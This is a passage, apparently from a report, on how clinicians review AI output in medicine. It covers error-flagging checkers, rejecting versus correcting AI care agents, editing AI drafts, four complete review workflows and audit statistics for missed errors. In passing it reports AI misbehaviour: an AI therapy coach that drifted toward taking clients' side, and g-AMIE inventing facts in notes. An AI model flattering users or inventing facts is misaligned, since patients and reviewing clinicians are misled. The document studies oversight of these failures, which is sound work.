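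A second model can also point out a specific problem, such as a report that describes a fracture on the right but diagnoses one on the left. Judging a named error should be easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with AI checkers on research-level mathematics. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors. Clinicians may benefit in the same way, but the experiment did not include any.

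In radiology, language models can quickly flag reports that may contain errors. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 95,582 reports from a hospital in Kunming. Senior radiologists had already reviewed the reports as part of routine work, but 4.6% still contained an error visible in the text, such as a contradiction or the wrong side of the body. When the language model Qwen3 flagged a report, it was right 90% of the time.

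Wang and colleagues also gave Qwen3 and three radiologists 300 reports that all contained errors. Qwen3 found and correctly classified 96% of the errors, taking 5.8 seconds per report. The radiologists did so for 45% to 67%, taking 56 to 68 seconds. A radiologist who noticed an error but put it in the wrong category got no credit. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier test with planted errors in which the gap was much smaller. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists and 80.0% for other radiologists. GPT-4 took 3.5 seconds per report, and the fastest radiologist took 25.

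These comparisons measure how well a model performs alone, not how well a radiologist works with its list. Wang's model also had only the text, so it could not detect anything the radiologist had missed on the image. A checker that also uses the image may do slightly better. The same review reports that one such tool identified left-right errors with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 97.4% when it used only text. A commercial text-based tool had a false-positive rate of 64% on the same task.

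False alarms are also common when the checker has to judge medical content. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a second model checked AI answers against passages from heart-disease guidelines. Only 45% to 51% of its objections pointed to real errors.

A list with that many false alarms could still save time. In the earlier example of 60 drafts with six errors, a doctor who spent a minute on each draft found 2.36 errors in an hour. Suppose a second model lists ten possible errors, five of them real, and the doctor needs a minute to judge each one correctly. The doctor then finds five errors in ten minutes and has 50 minutes left to look for others.

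But reviewers may not judge the objections on the list correctly. The clinicians who judged possible errors in the census of AI scribe notes accepted nearly all of them. If half the objections are wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all changes one correct statement for every error fixed. The list should show the relevant line of the chart beside each objection so that the reviewer can quickly reject the wrong ones.

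### Reject or correct?

Once a reviewer has found an error, the quickest response is to reject the AI's answer and let it try again. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with AI systems that manage a patient's care step by step. They replayed 300 cases, most of them real hospital admissions, giving the AI test results as they would have arrived. At each step the AI had to choose tests and treatments and decide whether the patient could go home.

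To test feedback, the researchers stopped at the AI's first serious error and continued from that point in different ways. In one version, they told the AI only that its decision was not accepted and to reconsider. In another, they told it what the problem was, what to do instead and why. Clinicians judged the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the AI had received.

| Result | Rejection only | Correction with reasons |
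|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Error resolved and next decision acceptable and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially harmful problem within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Corrections worked about equally well as a structured list or as ordinary prose (72.6% resolved), so a clinician doesn't need to fill in a form.

The new problems rarely came from a mistake in the correction. Claims that the latest evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after a correction, compared with 13% after a rejection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the AI kept following the correction after the patient's situation had changed. For example, if a doctor tells it to withhold a drug because of a blood result, it may keep withholding the drug after the result returns to normal.

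Rejecting an answer can therefore take a hurried reviewer longer than correcting it. Suppose that rejecting takes 5 seconds, writing a correction takes a minute, and checking the AI's next answer takes another minute. If each attempt is as likely to succeed as in the experiment, resolving an error takes an average of 4.4 minutes by rejecting and 2.7 minutes by correcting. Correcting is quicker as long as each correction takes less than about two and a quarter minutes to write.

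If the AI is about to do something dangerous, the reviewer should still stop it first and explain afterwards. The correction should say when it no longer applies, such as "until tomorrow's blood test", though the researchers did not test whether this helps. The reviewer also needs to check both that the original error has gone and that the next few decisions are sound. Only 39.6% of corrected cases had a resolved error, an acceptable next decision and no new potentially harmful problem within two steps.

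The experiment did not measure how long the corrections took to write, and a tired doctor might write worse ones. Its results also apply only to AI systems that go on making decisions. A clinician can edit a draft note or message directly.

### What editing costs

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing AI replies to patients would need. They used a language model to match the content of AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. The best systems would reduce editing by 25% to 26% compared with starting from a blank page.

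This estimates how much the text would change, not how long the editing would take. It treats deleting a sentence as the same amount of work as writing one. It also assumes that the clinician would remove anything they would not have written, though a real clinician might leave a harmless sentence in.

When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it reduced editing by only 24%. Because clinicians disagree about what to write, a better general model may not save much more. The researchers recommend adapting drafts to the individual clinician.

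In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He warns that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend longer on it than on writing a new reply. He guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when doctors edit less than 30% of them.

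Hospitals may be able to reduce editing by choosing a different model. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians judged that replies from two models run by the hospital would need less editing than drafts from the record system Epic. The comparison covered only 51 messages, and nobody timed the editing.

Editing can also remove useful content. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the South Korean emergency department, edited notes scored lower than the raw drafts for completeness and slightly lower for correctness (4.38 compared with 4.45 out of 5). The edited notes were more concise (4.23 compared with 3.98) and just as clinically useful. Physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft and 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand, but they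 had already written up the same patients by hand before editing the drafts.

The evidence that editing made the notes worse is weak. The raters saw each raw draft six times, once with each physician's version, and may have started to recognise it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer statistically significant.

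One of the 50 drafts also contained a serious error, describing a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians deleted this when editing, but the least experienced physician left it in. Skipping editing to keep the notes complete would have left the error in every version.

### The case for shorter drafts

Most of the editing that Seegmiller and colleagues predict is deletion. The best commercial model's drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to write, but only 20% of the draft matched the clinician's reply. If the clinician wanted to make ten points, the draft would contain 21 or 22 points, including about four of those ten. The clinician would have to delete about 17 and add about six, so about three quarters of the changes would be deletions.

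Much of the extra material is medical advice. Without special instructions or training, models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their replies and a treatment plan in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of replies, and the models in only 2%. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

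A shorter draft that asked the right question would need less editing and contain less advice for the reviewer to check. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that software could sometimes just prompt the clinician to include a type of content, such as a question about medication, and let the clinician write it.

Shorter drafts can omit important information, however. When the researchers trained smaller models on real replies from clinicians, the share of the draft worth keeping rose from 12% to 22%, but the share of the clinician's reply that the draft covered fell from 31% to 17%. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* warns that missing information is harder to detect than invented content.

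Shorter drafts therefore suit replies to patients better than summaries of a chart. A doctor who has just read a patient's message can usually tell whether a three-sentence answer covers it, but one reading a summary of a long record may not know what is missing. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians found AI summaries wordy and repetitive, and 45% of the summaries also lacked thoroughness. For these summaries, it makes more sense to cut the repetition and keep every diagnosis, drug and test result that the next doctor will need.

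## What happened when whole review workflows were tried?

Most of the experiments so far tested one step of review, such as when a suggestion appears or how software marks possible errors. Four groups have tried complete workflows, in which AI and clinicians share the work from beginning to end. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In Kenya, expert raters found that clinicians made fewer errors when an AI checked their work, but a later trial did not show that their patients did better. The evidence for the other two workflows, a simulated clinic and a coaching service for therapy clients, comes only from ratings.

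### Breast screening in Sweden

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI risk score can show which mammograms need only one reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 105,934 women at four sites, half of them randomly assigned to the AI workflow and half to standard reading.

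In the AI workflow, a commercial system called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. At least one radiologist read every examination, unlike in the German scenario, where examinations tagged as normal went unread. The software failed for 342 women, and two radiologists read their images as usual.

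The AI also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more. The researchers let radiologists see the risk score from the start, but told them to turn on the marks only after reading the images themselves. They hoped readers would look harder at high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms on low-risk ones. This would make use of the low-prevalence effect, because readers would adjust their threshold to the actual risk.

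| Result | AI workflow (53,043 women) | Two readers (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI workflow found 29% more cancers than standard reading, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. It found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings, compared with 2.4. Differences in skill are unlikely to explain this, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

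The readers also used their own judgment. The researchers had told them to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the readers recalled only 38.9% of these women.

Missed cancers are the closest thing in this trial to escaped errors. Some appear as *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one. The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the counts in the table come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show only that the AI workflow was no more than 20% worse, and it did, but it did not show that the workflow prevents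 interval cancers.

The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save some women from advanced disease, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, though none of this increase was in the lowest grade.

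Hernström and colleagues counted readings but did not measure how long they took. The workflow removed second readings of lower-risk images, which are probably quicker than average. If a high-risk image takes twice as long to read as any other, the saving in time would be about three percentage points smaller than the saving in readings. Radiologists in the AI group also had to look at the AI's marks, but they would have had to spend 79% longer on each reading to use up all the time saved.

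The trial compared two complete workflows, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the second reader on high-risk images, the marks, or knowing the score. Two other studies suggest that the way AI is combined with radiologists matters. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a Swedish study that replaced one of the two radiologists with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. In Korea, where a single radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review advises against averaging the three results because the studies were designed to answer different questions. Their populations also differed, so the larger gain in MASAI may not be due to its workflow alone.

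Practice may have helped too. Sánchez reports that detection was about 20% higher with AI among the first 80,033 women in MASAI, though that difference could still have been due to chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the AI and came to trust it as they saw the results for the women they had recalled.

### Primary care in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o, reads the officer's notes during the visit. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red window signals a serious concern. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but doesn't have to change anything.

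Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which a clinical officer heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have missed the sound and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed the defect.

In this workflow, the AI reviews the officer's work. This solves much of the time problem, because software can check every visit for about four cents each, and nobody has to choose which cases to leave unchecked. The officer also needs almost no set-up time when an alert appears, since the patient is usually still in the room. But each alert is itself an AI suggestion that the officer has to judge. Review time is now spent on alerts, and whether there is enough of it depends on how many the AI raises and how many are worth reading.

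In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The current version runs each time the officer finishes a section of the record and answers in under three seconds on average.

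#### Fewer errors, according to raters

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. Outside physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. The table covers the seven-week main study period, and its percentages of visits with an error are calculated from the reported reductions.

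| Type of error | Visits with an error, no AI | Visits with an error, AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

The raters judged the written record, not the visit itself. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, so some of the improvement may come from better note-taking. Pairs of raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on whether a visit contained an error (0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and helped analyse it, and several of the researchers work for Penda.

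The gain came with longer visits, with a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Visits in which the AI had responded only a few times lasted about equally long in both groups, and the gap widened as the number of responses rose. Korom and colleagues conclude that officers spent the extra time dealing with the AI's feedback. This is plausible, but the number of responses is an imperfect measure of the amount of feedback, because it includes green ticks and because an officer who changes a decision sets off another check.

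By a rough calculation, the extra 3.4 minutes per visit come to 48 minutes for each treatment error avoided, or about 14 minutes for each error of any kind. Whether that is a good use of time depends on how much harm the errors would have done, which the raters did not measure.

#### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

Penda mainly measured whether officers acted on alerts by the share of visits "left in red", meaning the AI's last response on at least one part of the visit was still a red alert. For comparison, Penda also ran the tool silently for the officers who could not see it.

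At first, seeing the alerts made little difference, and both groups left 35% to 40% of their visits in red. Penda then made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, coached officers individually and told them how their rates compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. The AI group made 4% fewer treatment errors than the other group in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The officers who had left the most visits in red did not improve, and got worse towards the end.

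Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits where the AI's first response on any part was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group.

Rewarding officers for clearing red alerts is risky, because they can clear some of them by rewording the note. The colours did track the physicians' ratings, though. The physicians judged the diagnosis wrong or inadequate in 46% of visits where the AI's final response on it was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green (no problem flagged). An officer who takes green as proof that the diagnosis is right could therefore make an omission error, like the prescribing students whose software failed to flag the harmful drug.

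#### Patients did about equally well

In follow-up calls eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and none described harm caused by the AI's advice. Two reports concerned deaths, one in each group, and the AI had issued red alerts in both cases. The officer in the group without AI Consult could not see the alerts. The patient in the AI Consult group was an infant with low oxygen, and the alerts recommended giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not yet display reliably.

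A trial designed to measure patient outcomes followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and reported results for 9,691 patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI.

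After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that a study of hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

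Expert raters again preferred the AI group's work. Officers in that group had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both their diagnoses and their treatment plans. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the earlier study had largely disappeared.

One possible reason is that officers in the trial acted less on the alerts, since Penda added no incentives to use them. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% fully and 57% in part, and ignored 23%. The panel thought the officers had good reasons for their response in only 28% of cases. Correcting errors was therefore a bigger problem than detecting them.

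The trial also began just four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some officers in its control group had probably just spent weeks working with AI Consult. If they kept the habits they had learned, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

### A doctor reviews the AI's consultation

Google's g-AMIE is a chatbot that interviews a patient by text and leaves the decisions to a doctor. A second AI component checks each reply before it is sent and removes any diagnosis or advice specific to the patient. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A primary care doctor later reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can do this whenever there is time because the patient does not have to wait online.

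*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, two groups interviewed the same actors by text under the same ban on giving advice: doctors with up to about five years' experience, and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed all the notes without knowing who had done the interview.

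Reviewing a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 60% as long as a full text consultation in an earlier study. But doctors wanted a follow-up consultation in 6.7% of cases, and if each takes as long as a full consultation, the time saved falls from 40% to about 33%. Using text consultations as the baseline also makes the saving look larger, because typing to a patient is slower than talking. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' notes, probably because g-AMIE's were wordier.

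Independent doctors rated the overall quality of the reviewed cases favourably for 68% of the interviews by g-AMIE, compared with 35% of those by doctors and 43% of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They also approved of the reviewing doctor's decision more often when g-AMIE had done the interview, but still in only half of those cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because the reviewer had not edited the note properly, and seldom because information was missing.

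The human interviewers were at a disadvantage because they had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors in particular are used to giving advice as they go. Vedadi and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Google, acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

#### What the doctors' edits did

Raters saw each note before and after editing, so their ratings measure the effect of the review itself. Edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and made no difference in 43, so the errors that reviewers introduced outweighed those they corrected.

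This does not prove that patients would have been safer without the doctor. The raters may have judged some sensible edits harshly. For example, reviewers often deleted g-AMIE's long justification of its diagnosis, which makes a note quicker to read but may have lowered its score. Some also edited with billing or the next doctor in mind. And reviewers did correct facts that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong, according to a qualitative check. Such errors can affect the diagnosis, as when g-AMIE missed that a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

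The reviewers found the work tiring, and several wanted to ask the patient questions directly. That would take time, but it would also give them information the AI didn't have, and human reviewers help most when they have such information.

### Sampling conversations with an AI coach

Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, offers clients an AI coach to talk to between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 of these conversations in ten months. No clinician approved a reply before the client read it.

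The company relies on three layers of protection. Before release, psychologists write the coach's instructions and test new versions on simulated clients. One simulated client first asks for help with anxiety, then gradually reveals that they are taking more medication than prescribed. During each conversation, a second language model checks every client message for signs of danger. If it detects active suicidal thoughts, for example, it pauses the conversation, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist.

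Afterwards, another model scores the conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Psychologists and social workers then review some conversations, giving priority to those in which the safety system intervened and sampling low-scoring and unusually long ones more heavily. They also read a random sample of the rest to see what the scores miss.

Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the scoring model had flagged as in those it had not. The score is therefore useful for choosing what to read, but most of the poor conversations may still be unflagged. If the model flagged a tenth of all conversations, for example, that tenth would contain only about 31% of the poor ones. Scult and colleagues do not report how many conversations the model flagged, how many the clinicians read or how long the reading took.

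The reviewers helped mainly by finding faults that affected many conversations. They noticed that the safety system was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily, and the company adjusted its threshold. They also found that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people, partly because it retained too much of the earlier conversation and gradually shifted towards the client's view. The company shortened its memory in response. According to Scult and colleagues, later evaluation confirmed that both changes worked. Such corrections come too late for the client whose conversation revealed the fault, but they can prevent the same error in thousands of later conversations.

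This account is a company's description of its own product. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it, and the fifth works with it on research. There is no control group, so nobody can tell whether clients were safer than they would have been with another form of review or with no coach. Clients sounded more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, according to an automated score, but people may feel better after any conversation or after writing in a diary. The account does not report how many clients in danger the safety system missed, which is the figure that would matter most.

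Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review everything would be impractical and might even reduce safety, because people cannot stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. But the airport screeners checked baggage for an hour without losing accuracy, which is evidence against so firm a limit. Volume may also be less of an obstacle than it seems. At an assumed five minutes per conversation, reading all of them would take about 29,000 hours over ten months, or a total of 70 minutes for each clinician in the network. Delay is the stronger objection, because a client who writes to the coach at night would have to wait for a clinician to approve each reply.

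### Comparing the four

Each workflow changed a different part of the sum of what review achieves: the errors that reviewers meet, notice, properly correct or introduce.

| Workflow | Main change | Effect on clinicians' time | Evidence for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | More cancers noticed, with second readings only where risk was high | 44% fewer readings | Cancers confirmed in the laboratory; interval cancers no worse |
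| AI Consult | AI reviews every visit; coaching raised the share of problems corrected | 3.4 minutes more per visit in the first study, almost none in the trial | Ratings of records; no proven benefit to patients |
| g-AMIE | Better notes before review, though edits did more harm than good to diagnoses | About 40% less than a text consultation | Ratings of simulated cases |
| Grow Therapy coach | More poor conversations among those reviewed; fewer repeated faults | Not reported | Clinicians' and AI ratings, with no control group |

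MASAI has by far the strongest evidence, because a biopsy can show whether a woman had cancer regardless of the radiologist's or the AI's assessment. In both Kenyan studies, raters preferred the work of officers who had AI Consult, but neither study could show that patients recovered better. Most primary care patients get better anyway, so even a real reduction in errors may hardly change how many feel ill two weeks later. Better ratings don't prove that patients are healthier, but they still matter because a wrong prescription is a mistake even if the patient recovers.

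The time saved in MASAI may be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Every mammogram in Swedish screening already got two readings, so AI could remove one and a radiologist would still look at each image. Most draft messages, notes and alerts have only one reviewer, so a hospital that wants a similar saving there has to shorten that review or leave some suggestions unread.

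## How can a hospital measure missed errors, and when may it skip review?

Before a hospital leaves any AI suggestions unreviewed, it needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss now and how many more would go uncaught without them. Its ordinary records don't show either number. To count missed errors, the hospital has to recheck finished work, plant errors or compare two reviewers. To show that an AI errs in fewer than 1% of cases, it needs to audit about 300 cases and find no errors. Even then, the law may limit what it can leave unreviewed.

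### What ordinary records leave out

Record systems can count how often clinicians edit a draft, override an alert or sign a note, but these counts don't show how many errors clinicians miss. Suppose two clinics each handle 1,000 AI drafts, and reviewers at each clinic correct 18 errors. If the AI made 20 errors at the first clinic and 60 at the second, the records would look the same, but reviewers would have missed two errors at the first clinic and 42 at the second.

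An edit shows only that the clinician changed something. In the experiment on draft replies, some doctors edited a faulty draft and still sent the error. The number of edits also falls when the AI improves and when reviewers stop reading, so a manager can't tell which has happened.

Override rates are just as ambiguous, and an override may itself be a mistake. A signature is even weaker evidence, because a clinician can sign without reading. HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026) summarises a Lancet viewpoint, which describes human review of medical AI as often little more than cursory approval, partly because of time pressure. Records can at least expose the worst cases, such as a doctor who signs 50 discharge summaries in five minutes, too fast to have checked them.

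### Auditing finished work

The most direct method is to have another clinician check a random sample of outputs that have already gone out against their sources. Lijo recommends doing this blind, with an independent auditor looking for anything the person responsible for the task would have sent back. In a hospital, the auditor should not know whether anyone reviewed the output or what they changed. The sample also has to include unreviewed outputs, if there are any, or the hospital learns nothing about them.

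Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies a month, and its reviewers correct 200 errors before sending. Auditors check 400 of the sent replies and find an error in 12, or 3%. At that rate, the hospital sent about 300 replies with errors that month, and the reviewers corrected about 40% of all errors (200 of 500). With a sample of this size, the true share of faulty replies could be between 1.6% and 5.2%, so the reviewers may have corrected between 28% and 56% of errors. At five minutes each, the 400 audits take 33 hours. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many audits, or about 133 hours.

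Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only 80% of them, the true rate in this example is 3.75%. They may also disagree about what an error is, as the raters in Kenya often did. The hospital should write down its definition before the audit starts and have two auditors check part of the sample to see how often they agree. It also needs to keep the evidence, because an auditor can't check an AI scribe's note against a recording that the software has deleted.

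An audit finds errors after the output is sent, but sometimes early enough to help. If an auditor finds a wrong dose in a message sent last week, someone should phone the patient.

### Planting known errors

Airports test their security screeners with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual, then learns that the threat was artificial. This lets the airport measure detection during ordinary work and gives screeners practice at spotting objects they may never see in a real bag.

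A hospital can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in AI drafts. Suppose it plants 40 and the reviewers correct 24, or 60%. If they also correct 30 of the AI's own errors in the same drafts, the AI probably made about 50, and the reviewers missed about 20. With only 40 planted errors, though, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 43% to 75%, so the reviewers could have missed from about 10 to 40 of the AI's errors.

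This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. The best planted errors are based on mistakes the AI has made, including omissions, and adapted to similar cases. Even these may be too easy to notice, since the hospital can copy only mistakes that someone has already caught.

The seeds also have to be rare, or they will make reviewers more alert than usual. If the AI errs in 2% of drafts, one seed per 200 drafts raises the share with an error to about 2.5%. At that rate, 40 seeds require 8,000 drafts, or 20 working days in a department with 400 drafts a day. Measuring each reviewer separately would take far longer. A hospital may decide to keep seeding because it makes reviewers more careful, but the measured detection rate then holds only as long as the seeding continues.

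Unlike an artificial gun in passenger screening, a planted dose error can cause harm. The software should therefore hold every draft with a planted error after the clinician signs it, reveal the error at once, and restore the correct text before anything goes out. Until then, the draft must stay out of the patient's record, because a nurse, a pharmacist or another program might act on it there. Someone should also check every day that no planted errors remain.

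Even if the hospital holds back the draft, a reviewer may act on a planted error in another way, for example by phoning a patient about a false test result. For errors that could prompt such action, and for anything urgent, the hospital should use invented patients or closed cases, even though reviewers may recognise them as tests. The hospital should tell staff in advance that it plants errors, but not where. If it punishes people for missing them, reviewers will have a reason to hunt for planted errors instead of checking the draft.

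### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A hospital can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same outputs without seeing each other's results, then comparing the errors they found. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks.

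Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so their ten errors are probably about half of the total:

**estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20**

Together they found 16 different errors, so they probably both missed about four others. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard approximation gives a range of zero to nine.

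The formula assumes that the second reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first one found it. This is rarely exactly true, because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 40 errors, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each reviewer finds 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. On average, each finds 22 errors, with 17 in common, and the formula gives a total between 28 and 29. The reviewers have found 27 different errors, so the hospital concludes that they missed one or two, when they actually missed 13.

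Two reviewers who read the same persuasive AI draft may also overlook the same mistakes, and neither can find an error if the record lacks the information needed to detect it. In both cases, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. It can also be too high, for example if one reviewer concentrates on the medicines and the other on the patient's history, or if some of the errors they list are false alarms.

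The method requires two full checks of every output in the sample, each producing a list of errors, and someone has to decide which entries on the two lists are the same error. A hospital that already runs audits can save some of this work by giving auditors the AI's original draft instead of the edited version. The reviewer's corrections then serve as one list and the auditor's findings as the other. Screening programmes in which two radiologists read every mammogram already have both lists, if neither reader sees the other's verdict first.

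### How many clean audits are enough?

If an AI errs in 1% of cases, the chance that a random audit finds nothing wrong is 99%, and the chance that *n* audits in a row find nothing wrong is 0.99 to the power of *n*. After 299 audits, this falls just below 5%. A hospital that audits 299 random outputs and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For a low error rate *q*, the number required is approximately

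**clean audits needed ≈ 3 / q**

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 12 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |

A hospital needs more audits to justify skipping review when an error can do more harm. In Lijo's example, where a missed error counts as ten hours and checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of 0.85%, the hospital would need 352 audits that find no errors. If a missed error counts as 100 hours, it would need about 3,600.

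To pass, an AI usually needs a true error rate well below the limit. At a true rate of 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of getting through 299 audits without an error. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. A hospital can allow for one error and still show that the rate is below 1% if it plans 473 audits, or allow for two if it plans 628.

The hospital has to choose in advance how many cases to check. If it starts again after every failure until it gets a run with no errors, even a bad AI will pass eventually. Over ten attempts, an AI that errs in exactly 1% of cases has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

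The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they notice only half, 299 clean audits show that the error rate is below 2%, not 1%. The West China protocol set a looser limit of 5%.

Before it stops reviewing, a hospital needs to know how many more errors would escape, which a low error rate alone doesn't show. Lijo divides the time a change saves by the number of extra errors it lets through, to find how serious an error must be, measured in time, before the change stops being worthwhile. Suppose errors remain in 0.5% of reviewed replies and 0.7% of unreviewed ones, and skipping review saves a minute per reply. The hospital then saves 500 minutes for every extra error, so skipping review is worthwhile only if an escaped error is less serious than losing about eight hours of staff time. To detect a difference this small reliably, the hospital would have to audit more than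 23,000 replies of each kind. In practice, it can show that errors are rare in unreviewed replies, but it can hardly ever measure exactly how much review was helping.

### Where to audit, and when to start again

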